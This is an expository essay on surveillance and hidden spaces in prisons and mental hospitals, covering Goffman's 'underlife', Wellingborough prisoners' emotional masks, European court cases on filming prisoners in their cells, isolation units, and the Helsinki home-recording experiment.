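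According to Google Sightseeing's short blog post *Panopticon Prisons* (2008), the prison was completed in 1931 and held up to 6,000 people. With four round houses and one guard watching each, a guard would have had about 1,500 men to watch. Looking at each man for ten seconds would have taken him more than four hours. Armando Valladares, a political prisoner there in the early 1960s, later described how he and several others sawed through window bars and escaped, though the authorities soon caught them. Bentham had expected inspection to prevent this kind of slow work. The last prisoner left in 1967, and the prison is now a museum.

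### Did visibility produce self-discipline?

None of these prisons gave Bentham's idea a fair trial. Arnhem had no view into the cells, and Stateville had the view but no hidden watcher. Presidio Modelo had both, but probably far too many prisoners for each guard, and an account of one escape is little evidence of how the other men behaved from day to day. The mechanism failed partly because nobody built it properly, but that is an awkward defence of Bentham because the trouble came from things that any real prison has to deal with. Guards have to leave the tower to enforce anything, and prisoners have years to study them.

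The record shows more clearly that a round building with a tower in it doesn't make people obey. At Stateville, staffing, gangs and Warden Ragen's authority seem to have mattered much more than lines of sight. Stateville is only one prison, and its population changed along with its management, so comparing its different periods can't show that visibility had no effect. Ragen may well have found the towers useful.

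Foucault's account is harder to refute with evidence from actual prisons. He called the Panopticon the diagram of a mechanism of power in its ideal form, free of obstacles and friction, so finding plenty of both in real prisons would not have surprised him. But the prisons can't count as evidence for him either. The men in a quiet cell house under Ragen might have made the rules their own, feared Ragen, or kept an eye on the tower. Telling these apart would require knowing what the prisoners did when they were sure nobody was looking, and a watched person may never be sure of that.

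## Hidden corners in a mental hospital and in prisons

Accounts of the panopticon prisons are mostly about where the guards could see. Goffman's essay on the "underlife" of a mental hospital, the third of the four essays in *Asylums*, is about what inmates do where staff can't see or don't bother to look. He used "underlife" to mean all the unauthorised practices that people in an institution keep going between them, and compared it to a city's underworld.

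### A year at St. Elizabeths

St. Elizabeths, the federal mental hospital in Washington, held more than 7,000 patients when Goffman spent a year there in the mid-1950s. Most of them stayed for weeks or months, but those who didn't recover might stay for life. Goffman had a fellowship at the National Institute of Mental Health and, according to Gambino, told the hospital's administrators beforehand that he must be able to report what he found without censorship. He then worked as an assistant to the athletic director and wandered the wards freely. Only a handful of administrators knew his real purpose.

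Goffman writes in his preface that he spent his days with the patients, avoided socialising with the staff and carried no key. If anyone pressed him, he said he was a student of recreation and community life. Preserved Stories' *In Asylums (1961) Goffman analyzes the inner workings of total institutions* quotes the passage.

Goffman's disguise as the athletic director's assistant helped him study hidden places, because patients had less reason to stop a card game for him than for a doctor. But he did not sleep on the wards, so he probably missed much of what went on at night. He gave no counts and had no comparison group, and Gambino found no sign in the book that he had interviewed patients systematically. His descriptions of how a hiding place felt are therefore his own. He openly called the account partisan, because he thought any faithful picture of the patients' situation would have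 to be.

### Woods, bedrooms and blankets

Goffman wrote that the hospital had three parts for each patient. The first was out of bounds. In the second, which he called surveillance space, a patient needed no excuse to be present but was under the usual authority and rules. In the third, the free places, the staff exercised less authority than usual. Patients drank in a patch of woods behind the hospital and played poker in the shade of a large tree near the middle of the grounds. Sometimes they went to a free place only to get away from the staff and the crowded, noisy wards. Goffman sensed relaxation and self-determination in these places, in contrast to the uneasiness he sensed on some of the wards.

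A tree in the middle of the grounds gave little cover. Anyone crossing the lawn could presumably have seen the poker players, so the game must have depended on how staff responded as well as on what they could see. The woods hid the drinkers better, but an attendant who wanted to find them could simply walk in.

In some free places, a group of patients claimed the right to keep out uninvited patients. Goffman called these places group territories. The Mehinaku men's house worked similarly, although there the whole village accepted the claim.

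A personal territory belonged to one patient. The best kind was a private bedroom, which only a few patients had and might stock with a radio, some detective stories and a bag of fruit. On some wards, a patient with no such territory would carry a blanket around all day, lie on the floor and cover himself completely with it. People at the hospital regarded this as severely regressed behaviour. Goffman thought the patient had made a small space over which he had some control.

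Inmates also need somewhere to keep things, especially forbidden ones. Goffman called such a place a stash. Where staff can open every locker, an inmate may have to use a pocket or a bag he carries all day. A stash hides an object, not a person, so someone who is always in sight can still have one. Staff can end it by searching him, without watching him for the rest of the day.

### A self apart from the role

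Goffman called such practices secondary adjustments. A secondary adjustment is a habitual arrangement in which a member of an organisation uses unauthorised means, pursues unauthorised ends, or both, and so gets around the organisation's assumptions about what he should do and get, "and hence what he should be". Gambino's two examples from the hospital are banging a cup on the table and running a small business selling sweets and cigarettes.

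On admission, a total institution typically weighs, photographs and fingerprints a person, lists and stores his belongings, cuts his hair, and puts him in its own clothes. Goffman argued that these procedures shape the newcomer into an object that the administration can handle easily. From then on, nearly everyone he meets treats him as a patient. Selling cigarettes earns him a little money, but it also makes him a shopkeeper for part of the day, with customers and a reputation for fair or unfair dealing. Goffman concluded that people get their sense of self partly from such small acts of resistance, and that personal identity "often resides in the cracks".

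On this theory, a practice creates distance between the person and the role because it is unauthorised, so it does not have to be hidden. A patient who bangs his cup does so in front of everyone, and annoying the attendant may be part of his aim. Hiding matters because the staff would stop the card game or punish the drinkers if they had to deal with them. Without hidden places, patients could still defy the staff openly, but they would suffer more for it, and the timid ones would probably give up.

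In another essay in the same book, however, Goffman says the self resides in the arrangements that surround a person, which "constitute" it, and is not a property of the person. On that view, the woods are among the things that make a patient who he is, rather than a place where he protects a self he already has. A hospital that fenced them off might then produce a different man who did not miss them. Altman's theory had the same difficulty with people who stop wanting privacy.

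Patients could also find a sense of self in activities that the hospital arranged. "When I dance, I'm somebody," one of them told a visiting journalist about the dance therapy sessions, which Gambino uses as evidence against Goffman's bleak picture. Only a small number of patients took part, but they found this sense of being someone in a scheduled hour with a staff member in the room. Goffman himself did not think the underlife was altogether good for patients, because it kept them so busy distancing themselves from the hospital that they formed few real bonds with each other.

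### Staff who look away

Goffman wrote that staff either didn't know about the free places, knew and stayed away, or gave up their authority when they entered. A place that staff don't know about is protected only until someone finds it. Their tolerance can protect a place for years, but an attendant can withdraw it quickly, so patients who depend on it have a reason to stay on good terms with him.

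Staff have their own reasons to tolerate some rule-breaking. The sociologist Gresham Sykes, who studied a New Jersey maximum-security prison in the 1950s, argued that guards could not run it by force alone. They needed prisoners to cooperate, and they got that cooperation by overlooking minor offences. A guard who reported everything he saw would have had a much harder job.

Staff may also be distracted. *The Inmate as the Nonperson* draws on interviews with men in a prison system in the American Midwest, who described conflicts between staff as a breach of security because quarrelling staff focused on the quarrel instead of the inmates. The men also said that staff talked about their own personal lives in front of inmates as if nobody were there. So the guards were using the inmates' living space as their own backstage, and the inmates were learning a good deal about them.

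A working camera would remove much of the protection that comes from staff ignorance or distraction, provided someone examined the pictures. It would also make it harder for staff to tolerate rule-breaking. An attendant who ignores a poker game can ordinarily say that he never saw it, but not when his supervisor has a recording of him walking past the table.

### Masks at Wellingborough

Crewe, Warr and colleagues (2014), in *The emotional geography of prison life*, found a similar geography in a prison, although the men were hiding feelings more than forbidden acts. They studied Wellingborough, a medium-security men's prison in the English East Midlands, in 2002–2003. Of the four co-authors, Ben Crewe was the visiting researcher, Jason Warr was serving a life sentence there, Alan Smith taught philosophy part-time, and Peter Bennett was the governor.

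The article relies mainly on Crewe's interviews and observations. He hadn't asked the men about space. They brought up particular places while talking about how they adapted to prison, so he is less likely to have led them to the idea. For the same reason, the interviews are a poor guide to how many prisoners felt this way.

The men put on what they called masks or fronts, mainly for other prisoners to see. Crying in the yard would have brought ridicule, and a man who looked weak risked exploitation. Crewe and colleagues distinguish masking, which is hiding a feeling, from fronting, which is faking one. A frightened man who keeps a straight face is masking, while a mild man who lets others know he might use a weapon is fronting. Several men said they couldn't be caring in prison, and some hid their excitement about early release, partly out of consideration for men with longer to serve.

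Prisoners also performed for the staff, whose reports helped decide how a prisoner progressed through the system. An outburst of anger that would pass without comment outside could count against him.

Many men said they could relax only in their cells. One, Zack, had to cry about twice a month "just to let the tension out", and did not like people to see it. Another, Sid, joked all day to hide his pain, then stopped pretending when he got back to his cell, where he felt it again. This was harder for men who shared a cell. Crewe and colleagues mention research on prison workshops where the noise of machinery lets a man be alone with his thoughts in a room full of people. Some prisoners have sought solitary confinement so that they could let their guard down away from other inmates, though they were still under the control of staff.

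### Rooms where men could drop the mask in company

Men at Wellingborough also showed emotion in a more surprising place, the visits room, where officers and other prisoners could see them. They kissed their children, held their partners and sometimes wept when the visit ended. Nobody talked about it afterwards on the wings. Prisoners generally thought it unacceptable to mock a man for being tearful with his partner or tender with his children, and the article calls what they had seen there "disqualified information". The Mehinaku showed similar restraint about theft.

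Classrooms and the chapel had their own rules too. Men kept strict accounts of what they lent each other on the wings, but exchanged ingredients freely in cookery lessons. In pottery they praised one another's work, and in sociology they admitted they were unsure and made fun of their own prejudices. Crewe and colleagues call such places emotion zones, and argue that Goffman's front and back regions do not describe them well.

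The teachers worked to make the prison classrooms friendly. They brought biscuits, used first names, joked about the stricter officers and told the men more about their own lives than the rules strictly allowed. They played down their keys and their power to report prisoners for breaking the rules, but they still had that power, and the men relied on them not to use it lightly. The friendly relations rarely lasted once the men were back on the wing.

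The men in the cookery class could relax with a member of staff a few feet away, so people do not always need to be unobserved to relax. The men seem to have needed watchers who would not hold what they saw against them. But Zack did not cry in the pottery class, and the men left the visits room and the classroom after an hour or two.

### What prisoners want from a prison

In *Living in Prison* (1977), the psychologist Hans Toch drew on interviews in New York State prisons to identify eight things prisoners look for in their surroundings: privacy, safety, structure, support, emotional feedback, social stimulation, activity and freedom. A questionnaire developed in the same research made prisoners choose between these in pairs, so it measures how strongly a man wants any of them less well than it measures which he would put first.

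Toch used "privacy" to mean peace and quiet, away from noise and crowding. A man's resentment of the guards' control over his conduct would have counted under "freedom". Privacy's place on the list is therefore mainly evidence of the strain of living among other prisoners. A silent single cell might fully satisfy Toch's privacy concern even with a camera in the ceiling.

The prisoners Toch studied had different priorities, so no single environment would have suited them all. A man who wanted quiet might be happy in a storeroom job that would bore another. Researchers in this tradition call such a sheltered spot a niche. Seymour (1980) used the phrase "ameliorative environments" in *Niches in Prison*, a dissertation on maximum-security institutions.

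### Assaults happen out of sight too

Safety is also on Toch's list, and it can conflict with privacy. A man can cry unseen in a corner that staff can't see into, but he can also beat somebody up there. In a survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics for 2011–12, about 4 per cent of state and federal prisoners reported sexual victimisation in the previous twelve months, and slightly more reported incidents involving staff than incidents involving other inmates. So a camera may protect prisoners from staff as well as from each other.

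Hidden life can also have its own rulers. *The Hidden Life of Polish Prisons* describes an institution where the prisoners had formerly been divided into two camps, and refers to the prisoners' own order as a second authority beside the staff. The staff judged this hidden life decidedly negative. They had an interest in saying so, since it competed with their authority, but a prisoner at the bottom of such an order might well have agreed.

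Fear harms prisoners even where attacks are rare. Sykes argued that the possibility of violence wears prisoners down as much as the violence itself, and Crewe and colleagues think this explains why even men who feel personally safe find the atmosphere tense. A prisoner who expects an attack gets no rest from an unwatched corner, because he has to watch it himself. He has good reason to want a camera there and might relax more with one.

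The evidence from Wellingborough supports both sides of this argument. The reports that staff wrote made prisoners more careful about using violence, which according to Crewe and colleagues reduced the general insecurity. The same reports also added to the surveillance and gave the men another reason to hide their feelings. The article doesn't measure either effect, so we can't tell from it which was larger. The gains and losses would also fall on different people. Some prisoners are attacked far more often than others, and staying out of the drug trade lowers a man's risk. A prisoner who is rarely attacked may therefore value a blind corner that a weaker prisoner dreads.

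Rules can separate the two interests to some extent. The standards that the US Department of Justice issued in 2012 under the Prison Rape Elimination Act require prisons to consider "blind-spots" when they plan staffing and video monitoring. Prisons must also let inmates shower, use the toilet and change clothes without staff of the opposite sex seeing them naked, except in emergencies or incidentally during routine checks. The classrooms at Wellingborough suggest another approach. A teacher in the room could call for help if a fight broke out, but didn't want to record who had been close to tears. However, a prison can't provide this kind of sympathetic supervision on every landing all night.

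### Wanting a corner and needing one

Patients and prisoners seek out places where staff or other inmates have less control over them. Goffman observed this at St. Elizabeths, and the men at Wellingborough described it without being asked. *Asylums revisited*, a study of the same hospital about twenty years after Goffman's book, reports that secondary adjustments, Goffman's term for unauthorized ways of getting around an institution's rules, were still going on there.

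The claim that people could not cope without such places is inferred from thin evidence. Zack said that he would go mad if he didn't cry, and another prisoner said that without his art he would be "running around like a raging lunatic". Both were predicting how they would react to conditions they had not experienced, or at least not for long. The art classes also gave the second man something to think about and people who took him seriously, and he might have needed those far more than relief from the wing.

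Another problem is that patients at St. Elizabeths could get to the woods only if they were well enough for the staff to let them out on the grounds. If the poker players seemed saner than the men under blankets on the back wards, free places might have kept them sane, or the hospital might have let them out because they were already saner.

Neither Goffman nor Crewe and colleagues compared people who had lost their hiding places with similar people who had kept them, a comparison also missing for the Mehinaku. *Asylums revisited* questions whether living in an institution necessarily leads to secondary adjustments. If some patients live in one for years without making any, those patients at least can manage without them, but a visiting researcher would get the same impression from patients who hid their adjustments well.

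## The strictest prisons: cameras in cells and isolation units

Many of the men at Wellingborough could drop their masks only in their cells. A camera that films the cell day and night takes this refuge away, and a prisoner who is rarely allowed out has no free places elsewhere to replace it. Prisoners in the Netherlands, France and Russia have challenged such filming in court. Their cases are a good source on what it involved, because the prisoners had to explain how it harmed them and the authorities had to explain why they wanted it.

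### Volkert van der Graaf

In May 2002, nine days before a Dutch general election, Volkert van der Graaf killed the politician Pim Fortuyn. Two days later the authorities put him in solitary confinement in a unit for detainees with mental problems. He had no newspapers and no contact with the outside world except through his lawyers. The governor also ordered permanent filming of his cell. The European Court of Human Rights later reviewed each of the governor's orders in *Van der Graaf v. the Netherlands* (2004).

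Dutch rules from July 2002 called for a camera that could show the whole room. By then the prison had installed an infrared camera, which disturbed the prisoner less at night. The judges did not record who watched the screen or whether the prison kept the images.

The governor's main stated worry was suicide. A psychiatrist found no sign of mental disorder but could not exclude a "balance suicide", one that a healthy person chooses after weighing things up. A forensic psychiatrist who examined van der Graaf in early June also found no disorder that would raise the risk, but warned that suicide is extremely hard to predict. The governor argued that nobody had ruled out the risk. No examination could have done so, since nobody can prove that a person will never choose suicide.

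On 7 June he extended the filming, partly because van der Graaf had shown emotion and "got watery eyes" the day before, in a conversation about his future. Another reason was a letter in which van der Graaf's lawyer expressed concern about his client's well-being. As at Wellingborough, showing emotion to staff could count against a prisoner. A prisoner who learns this has good reason to hide his feelings, which makes the footage less useful for judging his state of mind.

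Van der Graaf appealed repeatedly within the Dutch prison system. The appeal bodies eventually rejected all five orders to film him from 29 May to 5 July, because each lacked either a proven need or a legal basis, but by then the prison had already filmed him under them. On 5 July the justice minister changed the regulations to allow filming when a prisoner's escape or ill health could cause great social unrest, and the governor issued a new order the same day.

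In the explanatory note, the minister conceded that filming might put a prisoner under great psychological pressure, and therefore required a doctor or behavioural expert to see the prisoner every week. The Appeals Board later held that this weekly check was not compulsory when the reason for filming was social unrest. It also rejected the argument that the camera was ineffective, reasoning that although the camera could not prevent "the unavoidable", it was a way for the authorities to carry out their duty to try. By that reasoning, filming is worthwhile partly because it lets a prison show that it did what it could.

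On 11 July van der Graaf began a hunger strike against the camera. It lasted 70 days, until the head of the prison's supervisory board brokered an agreement. The prison then filmed him only in the evening and at night.

He told the European judges that the filming had felt like a threat to his existence, stripped him of his identity and made him an object of research. A letter from his own general practitioner about his physical and mental health was dated more than five weeks into the hunger strike, when the effects of the camera would have been hard to tell from those of not eating.

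The judges accepted that four and a half months of filming may have distressed him. But they found no objective proof of suffering severe enough to count as inhuman or degrading treatment, which Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids. They called the filming a serious interference with his private life, which Article 8 protects, but found it justified because the state had a heavy duty to bring him to trial alive, he had made the risk hard to assess by refusing to talk about the killing, and each order lasted only two weeks. They declared the case inadmissible, so it never reached a full judgment.

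The Amsterdam Court of Appeal called his conditions of detention extremely burdensome and treated them as a mitigating factor, but gave him the same eighteen-year sentence as the lower court.

### Salah Abdeslam

Salah Abdeslam was the only survivor among the men who carried out the attacks of November 2015 in Paris and Saint-Denis, which killed 130 people. France held him alone at Fleury-Mérogis, near Paris, in a cell of about nine square metres. In June 2016 the prison administration ordered that the cell be filmed around the clock for three months.

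Accounts differ on the number of cameras. His lawyer, Frank Berton, spoke of "half a dozen", a figure that appears in the Tribunal administratif de Versailles' *Ordonnance du 15 juillet 2016* (2016). Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for French doctors, reported two in an article published before the ministry issued its rules for the filming. The judges did not settle the question. Two well-placed cameras would probably cover nearly all of a room that size.

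The Ministère de la Justice's *Arrêté du 9 juin 2016 portant création de traitements de données* (2016) limited what the cameras could collect and who could see it. The head of the prison individually authorised the officers who watched live. The system recorded pictures but no sound, and the ministry ruled out linking it to biometric equipment. A screen inside the cell gave Abdeslam some cover, because the camera could pick up only a blurred image of him behind it. The prison kept recordings for a month. During the first seven days, its head could view them if there was serious reason to fear suicide or escape. After that, they could be viewed only as part of an official inquiry. The system also logged each time someone viewed the recordings.

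None of this kept details of his life in the cell out of the newspapers. A member of parliament visited on 29 June with two journalists, and an article appeared four days later. Abdeslam complained that people who observed him passed private details to the media, while he had no access to them. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, treated this as a complaint about misuse of the information, with no bearing on whether the filming was lawful. The distinction makes legal sense, but the information would have been harder to misuse if nobody had been collecting it.

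Berton told reporters that his client, Abdeslam, talked of nothing but cameras. "It's an obsession for him," he said, according to DW's *French judge rejects Paris terror suspect demands* (2016). This is weak evidence that the cameras harmed Abdeslam, because it comes from his lawyer and he was also in isolation and facing trial for mass murder. The Tribunal administratif de Versailles noted that Abdeslam had cited experts' general warnings but no facts about his own condition, and that he had never asked to see a doctor, though he could have at any time.

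Both French rulings came from urgent proceedings, in which a judge intervenes only against a serious and obviously unlawful breach of a basic freedom. Abdeslam lost at Versailles on 15 July and at the Conseil d'État on 28 July. The Observatoire international des prisons' *Recueil de jurisprudence* (2019), a collection of rulings by a prisoners' rights group, reprints the main passages of the second decision. The judge accepted that Abdeslam might have shown no suicidal tendency, but thought the gravity of the attacks and the chance of help from a terrorist organisation made very close surveillance necessary. He found the filming proportionate because of its limits, which included the privacy screen, the lack of sound, the short storage period and the lack of biometrics.

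Abdeslam's lawyers had also argued that a minister's order could not authorise the filming without an act of parliament. By the time the Conseil d'État ruled, parliament had added a suitable article to the prison law. In both France and the Netherlands, part of the legal authority for the filming came after it had begun.

### What the French doctors said

Nobody had asked the head doctor at Fleury-Mérogis about the effect of permanent filming on Abdeslam's health, although medical and prison staff met regularly to discuss security measures that might harm prisoners psychologically. All the prison doctors Le Quotidien du Médecin contacted opposed permanent filming, even for him.

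Michel David, who led an association of prison psychiatrists, doubted that cameras would prevent suicide. He argued that a prisoner could still kill himself in front of one unless staff kept the lights on all night and woke him regularly, which he thought would amount to torture. The infrared cameras partly overcome this problem because they work in the dark, but a person watching the footage may still be unable to tell whether a man lying motionless under a blanket is asleep or dying.

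The Observatoire international des prisons went further and argued that filming increased the risk of suicide by making the prisoner more fragile. The psychiatrist Serge Tisseron asked what would become of a man serving a true life sentence with the cameras always on, and called the prospect worse than the death penalty.

France also had nine secure hospital units for prisoners in psychiatric care, and none of them filmed patients' rooms. Magalie Bodon-Bruzel, who ran one, said her team had chosen other methods, such as portholes. A nurse at a porthole can see as much as a camera shows, but she has to walk to the door, soon leaves and makes no recording. Bodon-Bruzel thought Abdeslam must be feeling worse because of the security measures, but would not offer this as a medical opinion.

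Michel Lejoyeux, a professor of medicine, pointed out that no comparative study of video in prison existed and told his colleagues not to call on science when their objection was ethical. The doctors' agreement carries some weight because they know how suicidal prisoners behave. But they had not measured a camera's effect on anyone, and the newspaper's sample included only doctors willing to talk. One of them said he had to leave his personal opinions outside the prison gate.

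### Cameras in every Russian cell

While the Dutch and French authorities each filmed one notorious man, Russia's justice ministry wanted a camera in every cell of its prisons, colonies and remand centres, with "no blind zones". Igor Gorlov, who was serving a life sentence for murder and other crimes, and two other prisoners, Denis Vakhmistrov and Viktor Sablin, complained about this. Their complaints led to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Gorlov and Others v. Russia* (2019).

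Screenshots from Gorlov's and Sablin's cells showed that the camera hung above the door at ceiling height and covered the whole room, including at least part of the bed. The two sides disagreed about whether the toilets had even the slight screen that Bentham had allowed his prisoners. The government said that partitions hid them. Gorlov replied that other inmates had screened his with cardboard, and that the prison later punished them and took it down. To use the toilet, he had to climb onto a brick base about half a metre high, where he looked straight into the lens.

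Many of the guards watching the screens were women. Vakhmistrov knew this because he sometimes heard a woman giving him orders through a loudspeaker. Unlike a prisoner in the Panopticon, he could be sure somebody was watching when he heard an order, but between orders he couldn't tell.

The technical standards required equipment that could store recordings for thirty days. But the judges saw no law or regulation on whether staff kept the recordings, who could open them or when they had to be deleted. Sablin said he feared the public might one day see them. All three men complained of humiliation and anxiety. The judges cited no medical evidence about any of them.

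The government had poor evidence that the cameras worked. It reported ten escapes before prisons installed cameras in 2010, seven in 2011 and 27 in 2013. Sablin pointed out that escapes had gone up, but the figures don't show that cameras caused the increase either, since other things may have changed in those years.

The European judges found a violation of Article 8 because Russian law lacked adequate safeguards. An interference with private life has to pass several tests in turn. The first is that it must be "in accordance with the law", which requires a law clear enough to protect people against arbitrary treatment. Russian law let prison staff film any prisoner, anywhere, for as long as they liked, without giving reasons or reviewing the decision. The filming failed this first test, so the judges did not consider whether it was necessary. They also did not decide whether women should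 have been watching the men.

The judges accepted that a prison might need to monitor some areas or some detainees permanently. They treated van der Graaf's case differently because each order in it applied to him individually, gave reasons and was limited to two weeks. If Russia had adopted rules like the Dutch ones, it might have been able to film some of the same men from the same angle, but it would have needed a reason for each man, which would be difficult for an entire prison population.

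The three men received no compensation for the filming. Judge Helen Keller dissented on this point, arguing that the decision made it cheaper for a state to violate everybody's rights than to violate a few people's. Five years later, after Russia had left the Convention, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on 35 more applications together in *Karavayev and Others v. Russia* (2024). Fourteen of them involved cameras in a lavatory or shower room. The court again found violations and awarded nothing for the filming.

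### Inside an isolation unit

Isolation units work mainly by keeping prisoners apart, and surveillance helps enforce this. The best-known American example is ADX Florence, a federal prison in Colorado that opened in 1994. Its most restricted prisoners spend 22 hours or more a day alone in a concrete cell with a solid outer door and a narrow window that shows little but sky. Many cells have their own shower, so prisoners have one less reason to leave. Cameras cover the corridors, while officers count the men, search their cells, read their letters and monitor their calls. The US Attorney General can order further restrictions on contact for some prisoners, and a 2001 regulation allows officials to listen to a prisoner's conversations with his lawyer if they suspect he is using them to arrange terrorism.

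The Security Housing Unit at Pelican Bay, in northern California, opened in 1989 with windowless cells in groups of eight. An officer in a control booth opened the perforated steel doors by remote control and could see the fronts of the cells but little of what happened inside. Prisoners exercised alone in a small concrete yard with high walls. In 2015 guards began checking on each man every half hour, day and night, to prevent suicides. Prisoners complained that the noise kept waking them.

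French prisons have run night checks on a smaller scale. Decisions collected by the Observatoire international des prisons describe checks on a man serving life for terrorism at Saint-Maur. On two nights a week, chosen at random by staff, a guard switched on the light at about 11.45 pm and again at about 2.30 am and looked through the peephole. The prisoner could not predict which nights he would be checked, but the light alerted him to each check.

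The prisoner produced medical certificates showing high blood pressure, but in 2014 the Conseil d'État refused to suspend the checks because nothing linked them to his condition. In 2016, however, a court in Limoges annulled a decision to increase another prisoner's night checks from one a month, because there was no evidence that he had become more likely to escape. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee (CPT) visited France in 2015, and its *Rapport au Gouvernement de la République française* (2017) also recommended a review of such checks, particularly the regular lighting of cells.

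### Talking through walls

Prisoners in isolation units still find ways to reach each other. They shout through ventilation ducts, or push the water out of a toilet and talk down the empty pipe. They also "fish" by sliding a weighted thread under the door for another prisoner to hook, so that he can pull a note across. None of this is very private, because neighbours and staff can hear a voice in a pipe, and a guard can see the thread and step on it.

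Talking through pipes and doors can still support a good deal of organisation. In 2013, men held in isolation at Pelican Bay led a hunger strike against long-term isolation, and about 30,000 prisoners across California joined at the start. The leaders came from rival ethnic groups and had got to know each other partly by calling from cell to cell. They also needed letters and supporters outside the prison.

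American prisoners of war in Hanoi used a method that needed no line of sight and no voice. In 1965 Carlyle Harris, an air force pilot who remembered the idea from a survival course, taught some fellow prisoners to tap letters on the wall according to this grid:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
| 2 | F | G | H | I | J |
| 3 | L | M | N | O | P |
| 4 | Q | R | S | T | U |
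| 5 | V | W | X | Y | Z |

The sender taps the number of the letter's row, pauses, and then taps the number of its column. C also stands for K, because the grid has only 25 places. Prisoners often signed off with GBU, for "God bless you". G is two taps and two taps, B is one and two, and U is four and five, for a total of 16. They could also send letters by coughing or by the strokes of a broom, so a man sweeping a yard could talk to a whole cell block.

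The code concealed the content of the men's messages better than it concealed the tapping. Guards knew about the tapping and punished men they caught, but they couldn't stand outside every cell, and signals sent by coughing or sweeping could pass as ordinary noise. A microphone in each wall would have removed most of this protection, because anyone with the grid could decode a recording of the taps at leisure. The French ministry's ban on audio surveillance therefore preserved a way to communicate that better equipment could easily have eliminated.

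Former prisoners have said the code kept them going through years of solitary confinement. But they were describing contact with friends, and the secrecy may have mattered mainly because the guards would otherwise have stopped that contact.

### Solitude without privacy

Van der Graaf was alone in his cell, but a Dutch complaints commission observed that the camera never allowed him to be "on his own". People usually get solitude and privacy together by shutting a door. In isolation, the prisoner has solitude without privacy, because he has no company but can't keep the guards out. He has less contact than he wants with his family and more than he wants with the staff. A single scale of contact, like the one used earlier to illustrate Altman's theory, would misdescribe him, because a rating of 2 might be the average of those two complaints.

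Studies of isolation units have found a great deal of distress. The psychologist Craig Haney interviewed 100 randomly selected men in the Pelican Bay unit and reported the results in *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and "Supermax" Confinement* (2003). Ninety-one per cent suffered from anxiety, 70 per cent felt close to a breakdown, 41 per cent had hallucinations and 27 per cent had thoughts of suicide. Haney had no comparison group from elsewhere in the prison, and he had given evidence against the unit in court. Some of the men may have been ill before they arrived.

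For *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (2010), Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed 247 male prisoners in Colorado. Some went into long-term segregation, and others stayed in ordinary prison or in a prison for psychiatric patients. The segregated men had high levels of psychological symptoms, but on average they did not get worse over the year, and some improved. Critics replied that many of the men in the ordinary prison had also spent time in punishment cells, which weakened the comparison, and that the segregated men had been in isolation before their first test.

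The disagreement is about whether isolation causes lasting damage. We can't tell from either study whether being watched causes lasting damage, because the isolated men lost company, work and most of their freedom to move when they came under closer supervision.

The domed prison at Arnhem offers a rough comparison, suggesting that isolation can do serious harm without constant watching. At least one of the Russians in the 2024 case lived in the opposite arrangement, with company in a dormitory but under a camera. Such men have complained bitterly, but nobody seems to have compared their health with that of similar men without cameras.

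Van der Graaf's case comes closest to separating the two. At the end of May 2002 the authorities moved him to another prison, where he could have visitors and follow the news, but they kept filming him. Six weeks later he stopped eating and named the camera as the reason. If loneliness had been his whole complaint, he should have protested less after the move. This is decent evidence that he minded being watched for its own sake, though it doesn't show that being watched made him ill. He also still had no contact with other prisoners in early June, and he was learning for the first time how the country felt about him.

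The European Court of Human Rights restated in his case that complete sensory and social isolation can destroy a person's personality, but it made no comparable statement about camera surveillance.

### The French units for organised crime

In June 2025 France passed a law creating special prison units for people held for offences linked to organised crime. The units are meant to stop prisoners from running or joining criminal networks while in custody, so they focus on limiting contact with the outside world. The Conseil d'État's *Décision du 28 octobre 2025* (2025) upheld the decree setting out the details.

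The justice minister decides who goes there, for a year at a time, and can renew the placement. Prisoners have a right to at least an hour a day outdoors and may work and take part in activities, but only with others from their own unit, or alone when security requires it. They keep restricted rights to visits, letters and telephone calls, but cannot use the rooms and small flats where other French prisoners spend longer, more private time with their families. They therefore lose a setting that is much like the Wellingborough visits room and probably better.

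The same decree deals with the anonymity of prison staff. Before a placement, officials also remove from the file anything that might endanger people or the prison if the prisoner read it. Both measures are meant to protect people from a prisoner who may be able to order a killing from his cell. They also limit what he can learn about the staff who are getting to know him. A doctor must give a written opinion when the head of the prison proposes to renew a placement, but the judges held that the authorities must consider a prisoner's health from the start.

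### What these regimes left unobserved

Some gaps in the surveillance existed because prisons lacked the staff or equipment to close them, and others because rules required staff to leave them open. Gaps that depend on rules can close quickly, as when the Dutch minister introduced a new ground for filming in only a day. The others last until someone finds the staff or equipment, or until software takes over the watching.

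For lack of means, staff in one or more of these prisons did not observe:

- what a prisoner thought, remembered or said to himself in silence
- the reasons for what they saw, such as why van der Graaf's eyes watered
- what he did with his hands under a blanket
- his pulse and other signals from inside his body
- the hours between night checks at Saint-Maur, and the minutes between the half-hourly checks at Pelican Bay
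- whatever passed on a screen while the operator was looking at a different one
- notes they did not find, talk in the pipes they did not overhear, and taps they did not notice or could not read.

Rules or deliberate policy also left these things unobserved:

- sounds in Abdeslam's cell
- a clear picture of him behind the screen
- his recorded movements after seven days, unless there was an official inquiry, and after a month, when the prison erased whatever no inquiry had called for
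- van der Graaf's cell during the day, after his hunger strike
- an American prisoner's talks with his lawyer, unless the Attorney General had ordered monitoring
- patients' rooms in the French secure hospital units, except when staff looked in
- the toilet in a Russian cell, if the government's account of the partitions is right.

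## Ten Finnish households under constant recording

Prisoners watched by camera have usually lost much else, so it is hard to tell how much of their distress comes from the camera. Participants in the Helsinki Privacy Experiment lived in their own homes, kept their jobs and friends, and could quit whenever they liked, so any distress they felt was much more likely to come from the recording.

### The equipment and the people

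Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, installed video cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households. They also logged the use of computers, the wireless network, smartphones, televisions, DVD players and customer cards, which shops use to track what a person buys. The households benefited from the equipment because it also served as a media centre with a television and WiFi.

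Twelve people took part in a study planned to last a year. According to a 2017 CNN article, most were in their twenties, though one was 60. Six were students and three had full-time jobs. They filled in questionnaires every month, and the researchers interviewed them after six and twelve months.

If those twelve were the only residents, at least eight of the ten homes had one occupant. These people could spend a whole evening alone and still be on camera, unlike the participants in most studies of solitude.

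### What they reported, and when

The paper covers the first six months of the experiment. In October 2012, the institute that ran it summarised the full year in *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance*.

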